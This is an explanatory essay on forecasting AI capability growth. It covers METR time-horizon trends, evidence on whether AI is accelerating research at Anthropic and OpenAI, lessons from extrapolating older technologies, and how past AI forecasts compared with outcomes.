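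The recent gains of Anthropic's smaller Opus models may partly be temporary too. dprkay puts their pace at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. If both trends continued, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. A likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which lets them catch up with Mythos but would not take them past it.

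dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. That would fit a growing contribution from AI, because two successive increases in the ECI slope would mean that the time horizon was growing faster than exponentially. But dprkay also warns that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

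### OpenAI's flat count of experiments

If coding agents have doubled the pace at Anthropic, similar agents should have had a large effect at OpenAI. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's internal data from November are evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI, measured in tokens, had risen by about 900% since July, and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 considers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so a large difference in agent quality is unlikely to explain why the effects differ.

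The flat count has at least two possible explanations. The extra code may contribute little to research, in which case AI adds less labour than the volume of code suggests. This would fit Naam's finding that models handle much shorter tasks in OpenAI's daily work than on benchmarks. Alternatively, compute may limit how many experiments people can run. AI could then still speed up progress by helping researchers design better experiments, but the count would not capture this.

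OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, but gw describes a company catching up on delayed work, which could explain the change without any help from AI. The comparison between the two companies weakens the case for a strong feedback loop across the industry. It is less informative about Anthropic, which may organise its research differently.

### Earlier automation or a runaway loop

Davidson considers it fairly clear from METR's assessment that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, because it is already much better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. In a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

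The other concerns what happens after full automation. Davidson asks whether the loop would keep accelerating even if compute stopped growing, and he goes through the three stages in turn.

- **Better models to more labour:** A moderate rise in the ECI recently produced a large increase in research labour, so this stage is much stronger than he used to think.
- **More labour to more effort:** The extra labour roughly doubled the pace before a shortage of compute held it back. That rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but a shortage could still take effect later.
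- **More effort to better models:** Part of the speed-up came from new methods such as reinforcement learning, so research effort went slightly further than he had expected.

In the formula above, he has raised his estimate of s a lot and his estimate of a somewhat, and lowered his estimate of b slightly. A reader who credits the speed-up to reasoning training rather than AI labour should raise s by less and lower b by more. There is therefore still a case for a loop even if AI contributed less than he thinks, because progress would then have come more easily than expected.

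The bottleneck may appear later because running experiments takes time even when researchers work much faster. Suppose that 70% of a research project is work that AI can speed up, and the other 30% is waiting for experiments. If AI makes the work x times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (0.7/x + 0.3)

times as fast. A 3.5-fold speed-up of the work doubles the pace. A tenfold speed-up gives 2.7 times the original pace, a hundredfold one gives less than 3.3, and no speed-up can give more than 3.33. A company that has just doubled its pace could thus be well on its way to a limit, although its recent progress would look like the start of a runaway loop.

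Faster AI researchers might get around such a limit by choosing better experiments, running smaller ones or making them more efficient. But some algorithms may be useful only in very large models. If many important advances are like that, researchers can't find or use them until the company has enough compute for larger training runs. METR reported that it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson counts this as evidence against the concern. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, so outsiders can't tell which limits METR considered or how far ahead it looked.

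Growing compute also eases the constraint. Kwa notes that if compute triples in a year, Greenblatt's formula gives 1.6 times as much effective research effort even without extra labour. A company can therefore accelerate for some time without meeting Davidson's stricter condition of a loop that sustains itself on fixed compute.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and that it could still go either way. He is less confident of a runaway loop than the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecasts in November. Cotra goes further and considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. A simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop fades. That would appear as a steeper straight line on a logarithmic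 chart of time horizons, while a self-sustaining loop would make the line keep bending upwards.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The proposed causes lead to different expectations about the next year, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Main cause of Anthropic's speed-up | Anthropic's next models | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A research loop that strengthens | Pace keeps rising | Speed up again as their agents improve |
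| AI help that does not compound | Pace stays near its new level | Speed up once as they adopt similar agents |
| Reasoning training that came late | Pace stays near its new level, then slows if reinforcement learning can no longer expand quickly | No second speed-up at OpenAI |
| A single jump at Mythos | Pace returns to about 15 AECI points a year | No lasting change |

The internal models are already evidence against the single-jump explanation. Distinguishing between the other explanations using only benchmark scores could take about a year. If a feedback loop raised Anthropic's pace from 29 points a year to 40, its models would be only five or six points above the old trend after six months, and the confidence interval for one model's score can be that wide. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the company would need harder tests to measure the difference.

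Data on how companies produce their models would be more useful. Developers could publish how much compute they need each quarter to reach a fixed score, which would separate gains due to better algorithms from those due to larger training runs. If they also published the share of training compute used for reinforcement learning, outsiders could check whether Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Data on the compute used in each experiment would help show whether OpenAI's experiment count is flat because of a chip shortage.

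A company could measure AI's contribution directly by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one. Few developers would refuse to take part, because nobody would have to work without AI. The company should compare research results, such as compute saved, because code output could rise even if the research did not improve. It could estimate s by repeating the trial with each new model, and a by varying the teams' compute budgets. The growing difficulty of finding ideas, b, would take longer to measure, because researchers would need to record how much effort each further gain required over several generations of models.

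## What does the record of other technologies teach about extrapolation?

AI capability trends are only a few years old, so nobody can yet check how a ten-year forecast of one turned out. Older technologies have decades of records. Some of their trends stopped. Others continued, in some cases after new methods had replaced the ones that produced them.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency publishes projections of solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares these projections with actual installations. The agency repeatedly expected new installations to level off at about their current rate, but they kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates, repeatedly projecting that their decline was about to slow.

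An observer had two good reasons to expect solar power to keep growing. First, its price was falling. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the cost of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and at $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10% a year, and each fall made solar power worth buying in more places. Second, solar power was far from any ceiling. Solar panels supplied only about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, and an S-curve at 1% of its ceiling has barely begun to slow.

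In the agency's defence, its main scenario counted only policies that governments had adopted or announced, and early solar power depended on subsidies that governments could withdraw. Readers who took the scenario as a forecast were assuming that no government would adopt further policies. But the falling price of solar power made subsidies matter less each year, and this was apparent at the time.

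### Airspeed

The Messerschmitt Me 209, a propeller aircraft, set the air speed record at 755 km/h in 1939. The jet-powered Fairey Delta 2 reached 1,822 km/h in 1956, and the Lockheed SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached 3,530 km/h in 1976. From 1939 to 1976, the record doubled about every 17 years. The 1976 record for jet aircraft still stands. If the doubling had continued, the record would now be about 28,000 km/h, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

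In 1939, an engineer could have correctly predicted that propellers would soon reach their limit, because they lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. But it would have been wrong to conclude that aircraft speeds would level off too, since jet engines were already in development.

By 1976, the case for a plateau was much stronger. Scott Alexander argues that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, and a smart economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind of engine. The economic argument mattered more. The rocket-powered X-15 had shown that faster flight was physically possible when it reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it aloft and it had fuel for only a few minutes. Satellites could photograph enemy territory and missiles could carry warheads, so air forces had little reason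 to buy anything faster.

### Transistor counts

Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's B200 chip had 208 billion in 2024. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years, the pace Intel co-founder Gordon Moore forecast in 1975.

The methods behind this growth changed. For about three decades, engineers mainly made transistors smaller, which also let them switch faster and use less voltage. Around 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because tiny transistors leaked too much current. Manufacturers later replaced flat transistors with ones shaped like raised fins, and Nvidia built the B200 by joining two large pieces of silicon.

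Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, did not keep up with transistor counts. It rose about 5,000-fold between 1971 and 2004, to 3.8 billion cycles per second, but less than doubled in the next 20 years. A forecaster who extended the transistor trend in 2004 would have predicted transistor counts correctly but greatly overestimated how fast an ordinary program would run.

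An observer in 2000 could have known that the existing methods would run out, because the industry's own roadmap marked future steps for which engineers had no solution. The roadmap also gave a reason to expect replacements, since chipmakers used Moore's forecast as a shared timetable and spent heavily to meet it, but nobody could have been sure that the replacements would arrive on time. Even a trend this long may be only approximately exponential. Farmer and Lafond mention studies of computing over longer periods that found superexponential improvement, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

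### Forecasting 53 technologies

People remember these three cases because the outcomes were striking, so they give little idea of how often trends continue. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, milk and beer, and tested how well a simple rule would have forecast them.

They describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

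y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. These shocks are permanent, unlike deviations from a fitted trend line. Suppose a product's price usually falls by 10% a year, but a new manufacturing process cuts it by 30% in one year. A forecaster who trusts a fitted line expects the price to move back up towards the line. A forecaster who uses the random walk starts from the new price and expects further falls of 10% a year.

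To forecast t years ahead from m yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond calculate the average change over those m years and extend it from the latest value. The error comes from two sources. The t future shocks add up, and together they contribute tK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it includes the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. Over t years, the error in the drift grows t times as large and its square t² times as large. Adding the two contributions gives

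expected squared error = K² · (t + t²/m)

A forecaster who also has to estimate K from the same m changes must multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m = 5.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each possible past date, using only the previous five yearly changes, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the number of years ahead roughly as the formula implies, but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match these errors by assuming that an unexpected change in one year tends to continue into the next. But the link between years had to be stronger than the average they found in individual cost records, so it may not fully explain the errors.

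Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. Trends did sometimes break, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Experts did not always do better, and for several decades they underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

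The result makes extrapolation look somewhat better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. These included nuclear electricity, crude oil and cane sugar. A forecaster working at the time could not have known which technologies to exclude.

Forecasters can also plot cost against cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by producing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two approaches and finds that using production gives only slightly better forecasts. When one approach missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Plotting AI capability against training compute instead of time may therefore improve forecasts very little while compute grows steadily, but it should help more if that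 growth speeds up or slows down.

### What six years of AI data can support

METR's original trend covered roughly six years, from 2019 to 2025, and the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 1.7 times a year. The table uses the formula with m = 6 and an assumed K of half a doubling, which puts growth in a typical year between 1.2 and 2.2 doublings.

| Years ahead | t + t²/6 | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
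|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

At six years, half of the squared error comes from not knowing the slope. If AI forecasts miss by as much as forecasts for the 53 technologies did, the squared errors double and the typical errors grow by a factor of 1.4, which raises the three-year error to 1.5 doublings. A range of two typical errors on either side then spans three doublings each way, which is a factor of eight, or 21 months earlier or later at seven months per doubling.

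Half a doubling may be too low for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, and their fitted line would put K at about 1.3 doublings for METR's trend. But that estimate extends the line beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost. METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 also looked smoother than such a high K would suggest.

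More frequent model releases do little to improve the estimate of the slope, because they do not make the record longer. In a random walk, the estimated slope, or drift, depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them. Extra models in between do help a forecaster estimate K, and they reduce the effect of measurement errors.

Starting the record at the 2024 speed-up cuts m from 6 to 2, which raises the expected squared error three years ahead from 4.5K² to 7.5K². With three or fewer yearly changes, the forecaster also cannot calculate the correction for an estimated K. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years, which favours using all the data. But that advice assumes that the drift and the noise stay the same, and AI's drift probably changed in 2024. The forecaster has to choose between a long record that mixes two rates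 and a short one that provides little evidence of how variable the new rate is.

Costs also have a more natural unit than AI capability. Farmer and Lafond note that even some of their cost records are hard to compare over time, because a modern television is much better than an old one. This problem is worse for time horizons, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty.

### Damped trends

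Forecasters in business often assume that a trend will fade gradually. In 1985, Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a method that does this with a damping factor φ between 0 and 1. If the current yearly change is b, the forecast change after t years is

b · (φ + φ² + … + φ^t)

The trend continues in a straight line when φ = 1. With a smaller φ, each year's change is a fixed fraction of the previous year's, and the total change approaches a limit of b · φ/(1 − φ).

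Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organised competitions since 1982 that compare methods on large collections of data, mostly from business and economics. Methods that damp a trend, flattening it over time, have generally forecast better than methods that extend it in full, especially further ahead. This held on average across the 3,003 data series in the third competition, published in 2000. A likely reason is that a steep recent trend is often partly luck, so extending it in full tends to overshoot.

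Damping greatly changes AI forecasts. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year. With φ = 0.8, the forecast falls to 2.7 doublings in the first year, 2.1 in the second and 1.7 in the third. A 16-hour horizon in April 2026 would reach a working year in August 2029 instead of May 2028, and would eventually level off at about 80 working years.

These competitions are weaker evidence about technologies whose progress has a known cause. Farmer and Lafond's undamped forecasts had no significant bias over the first 11 years, so damping would have made them too pessimistic on average. A forecaster who understands the causes of a trend can also estimate when they will weaken. Data centres under construction will supply compute on roughly known dates, and a damped forecast would lower predicted growth before then without a specific reason. Some causes could get stronger, such as AI's contribution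 to its own development, which METR assessed at Anthropic.

The boost from expanding reinforcement learning should weaken, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this will slow growth in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months until April 2027 and then returns to seven, the horizon reaches a working year in May 2029, only three months earlier than in the damped forecast. But the two forecasts already differ in April 2027, when the horizon is about 160 hours in the first and 100 hours in the damped one. Damping is a sensible default for a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of growth, but it is a poor substitute for estimating when those causes will run out.

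### Three curves from one starting point

A forecaster might start from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR could then measure reliably. Reaching a horizon of H hours takes

n = log₂(H/16)

doublings. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0. With a constant doubling time, the wait is n times that doubling time. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the geometric series gives 36 · (1 − 0.9^n) months.

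| Time horizon | Every doubling takes 7 months | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | April 2027 | March 2027 |
| One working year | May 2030 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 100 working years | March 2034 | May 2030 | July 2028 |

The two faster curves reach a working month about a month apart, a working year six months apart and 100 working years almost two years apart. The slowest curve reaches a working year two and a half years after the fastest.

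Measurements can hardly separate the three curves for the first few months. By October 2026, the curves give horizons of about 29, 51 and 53 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. A working week is 40 hours, so an interval of a factor of two in either direction would run from 20 to 80 hours and include all three values.

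The starting point matters less than the choice of curve. Restarting the 3.6-month curve from 40 hours in mid-November delays the projected date for the working month from April 2027 to June 2027, and for the working year from May 2028 to July 2028. A systematic timing error of a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, would move every date on that curve by about four months. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to seven delays the date for the working year by two years.

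### How to make a better extrapolation

Farmer and Lafond tested their rule on later data because a close fit to the past can be misleading, and Epoch AI did the same with curves of AI progress. In a 1998 study quoted by Sandberg and colleagues, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam generated artificial data from known growth processes and found that measures of fit alone were not a good enough guide to which process had produced the data. A test on later data is more informative, but only over the time spans it covers, so good six-month forecasts do not show that a curve will be accurate after four years.

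When several curves pass such a test, a forecaster should combine them instead of choosing the best. Combinations have a good record in forecasting competitions. In the fourth of Makridakis's competitions, held in 2018 with 100,000 data series, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods.

Combining probabilities works better than averaging dates, because some curves never reach the horizon in question and so have no date to average. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the seven-month curve, 40% to the constant 3.6-month curve, 15% to the accelerating one and 15% to an S-curve that levels off below a working year. The chance of reaching a working-year horizon is then 55% by the end of 2028 and 85% by the end of 2030. The weights are judgements, but stating them lets other people see how much of the forecast depends on each curve.

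The S-curve in the mixture also needs a ceiling, and estimates from early data tend to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues mention forecaster Theodore Modis's suggestion to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keep the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually means giving more weight to recent data. This reduces the bias toward low ceilings but cannot add information that the data lack.

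Each curve in the mixture needs its own interval, which should widen as the forecast extends further ahead. The formula t + t²/m gives a minimum rate of widening. A forecaster who draws a band of constant width around a trend line, however wide the band, assumes that shocks do not accumulate and that the slope is exactly right.

Finally, a forecaster should say in advance what result would count against the curve. For April 2027, the seven-month curve gives a horizon of 52 hours and the constant 3.6-month curve gives 161. Someone who holds the slower view could agree to abandon it if the best model's horizon is then above 105 hours, twice the forecast. Someone who holds the faster view could agree to abandon it if the horizon is below 80 hours. If the result is between 80 and 105 hours, neither would have to abandon their view.

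Testing whether doubling times are still shrinking will take longer. In April 2027, the accelerating curve is 1.4 times as high as the constant 3.6-month curve. By October it is three times as high, at about 1,500 hours compared with 500. Evaluators will need reliable tasks of that length to distinguish the two curves. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

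Alexander asks people who predict a plateau to say what causal model they are using, or why they reject the default of expecting a trend to continue for as long as it has already lasted. People who extend the curve should meet the same standard. *METR Time Horizons* comes close with its prediction about reinforcement learning. Its explanation will have failed if reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute by the end of 2027 and the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months.

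## How have AI forecasters' curves compared with what happened?

People who extend a growing series by intuition usually guess far too low, a tendency called exponential-growth bias. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people numbers and graphs that grew exponentially and asked them to continue the growth. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows about 2.7-fold at each step, so it reaches about 22,000 after five more steps. A guess of 2,000 would be less than a tenth of that. Explaining exponential growth to the participants did not improve their guesses.

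AI forecasters can plot the data on a logarithmic axis, where an exponential is a straight line and easy to extend, so the bias should affect them less. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits to a similar mistake. He had not fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. On the logistic scale behind the ECI, with a slope of 1, those steps are 0.71 and 0.81 units, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

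Todd also chose too low a growth rate, even though he understood how growth compounds. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. This error is more common in other forecasters' records than exponential-growth bias.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, held a tournament in 2022 for 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what happened in AI.

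| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who expected slow progress in language models would have missed all four, so these failures are not independent. But both groups clearly expected less progress than occurred.

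The same participants overestimated progress in green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The participants had trouble telling which technologies were about to take off, rather than underestimating all rapid growth.

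Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The questions favoured these rules, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Still, the result gives little reason to trust an expert's judgement over trend extrapolation for short-term forecasts.

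### Panels that followed the slower trend

The Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

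Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is one doubling every seven months, the pace METR originally reported. The experts' median forecast was therefore consistent with exponential growth, but at the older, slower rate.

Their longer forecasts are harder to explain. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in 17 months, by September 2027. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 would require only one doubling every two and a half to three years. This is the closest the expert forecasts come to exponential-growth bias. But the experts may have expected a slowdown or doubted that METR would have suitable tasks, and the medians of two separate questions need not match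 any one person's forecast.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that the 80% horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine, and considers this forecast on track. Naam converted ECI scores into an estimate of the 80% horizon and got 26.7 hours by September. If that estimate is right, even Todd's forecast was far too low.

Forecasters missed by more in mathematics. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried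 a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the panel's 60% looks reasonable for the final outcome. But spreading that 60% evenly over 15 years gives the first year only about 4%. Todd gave 7% for the period to December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

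### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people who were much more optimistic about the pace of AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

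| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
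| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting values for SWE-Bench and FrontierMath include scores from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open, so some participants started from much lower scores. Even so, the median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On FrontierMath, the median was more accurate than the forecast Todd made months later.

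Participants underestimated revenue the most in relative terms. Many expected it to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Unlike people with exponential-growth bias, these participants did multiply, but they used too small a number.

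Accuracy on benchmark forecasts is weak evidence of who is right on larger questions. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy was also unrelated to how likely they considered a long-term catastrophe.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI might arrive from the computation needed to train it instead of from benchmark trends. Like Erdil's later estimate, Cotra's model used biology as a guide to how much would be needed. Its reference points ranged from the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime to the total performed over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.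 The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Transformative AI is not yet here by most definitions, so the date itself is still open. But later reviewers could check the inputs, and they found a serious error in one of them. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two to three years. The only study available, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, had found a halving every 16 months in image recognition, and Cotra rounded that rate of progress down. Genewein and colleagues now estimate that algorithms make computing power go three times as far each year. Over five years, the three rates give very different results:

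- halving every 2.5 years: 4 times less computation needed
- halving every 16 months: 13 times less
- a threefold gain each year: 243 times less

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten concludes that the rest of Cotra's model was more or less correct, and that its forecast date would have been much too late even if Cotra had rounded the rate up. The commenter attributes the mistake mostly to bad luck, since there was only one study to rely on.

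Another commenter suspects that, under social pressure, the modeller might have offset a higher algorithm figure by adjusting something else to keep the final date respectable. The commenter cites Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to about 2040. Cotra attributed most of the changes to further thought and conversation rather than to events, and none of the five or so listed was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. A reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date in 2020. Social pressure could have influenced the original result, but the update doesn't show that it did. With or without such pressure, a model built from causes can miss by as much as a fitted curve, because an error in one growth rate compounds every year.

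### Greenblatt and Cotra change their minds

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that models would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

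That forecast proved slightly too slow. A 170-day doubling time, starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes, gives 7.5 hours in early February 2026 and 24 hours in late November. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and, on its new tasks, about a working week for the best models in November. Both forecasts are within a factor of two of the measurements, which is about the width of METR's usual uncertainty. The doubling time was further off, as METR's November estimate is about 110 days. Greenblatt had considered an average of 96 days unlikely.

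A reader asked at the time whether Greenblatt was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap rather than impressive. The later results support that objection. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in 2026, Greenblatt moved back towards forecasting faster progress. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They were about 20 times as long, and he thinks more than 100 times is plausible.

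On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised that a little in case the recent trend was faster. Three weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

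The March correction may have gone too far. Getting from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling every three and a half months. If the November figure of about 40 hours is right, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the revised guess. But METR has changed its tasks since then and the year is not over, so it is not yet clear which forecast is more accurate. Cotra had warned that METR might be unable to build tasks long enough to measure the year-end figure.

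### Changing dates at AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set their *AI 2027* scenario in the year they considered most likely, but their median dates were later. The most likely year can come before the median because progress could take decades longer than expected but only a few years less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* supplement, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

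The table gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the two main forecasters define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except for the last row, which applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April 2026.

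| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo made his largest revisions between 2018 and 2020. His median was around 2070 in 2018, around 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by November 2020. Newspapers that reported a postponement in early 2026 often compared the scenario's most likely year with the new median, which exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

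Lifland moved his date later in July 2025 partly because he had corrected errors in the forecasting model, and again in November because of early results from its replacement. The April 2026 revision was based more on events, including METR's new task set and Opus 4.6's strong results.

### How the authors grade the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario allows six months for a change that actually takes nine, the pace is 67%. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

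The total depends on how the group combines the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raised the February figure to 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. The group also published the wrong curve by mistake in a widely shared graph. METR's 80% horizon was growing at only 66% of that curve's pace, but at 104% of the pace of a central path from the forecasting model.

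Other results were mixed. In the scenario, the best SWE-Bench score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

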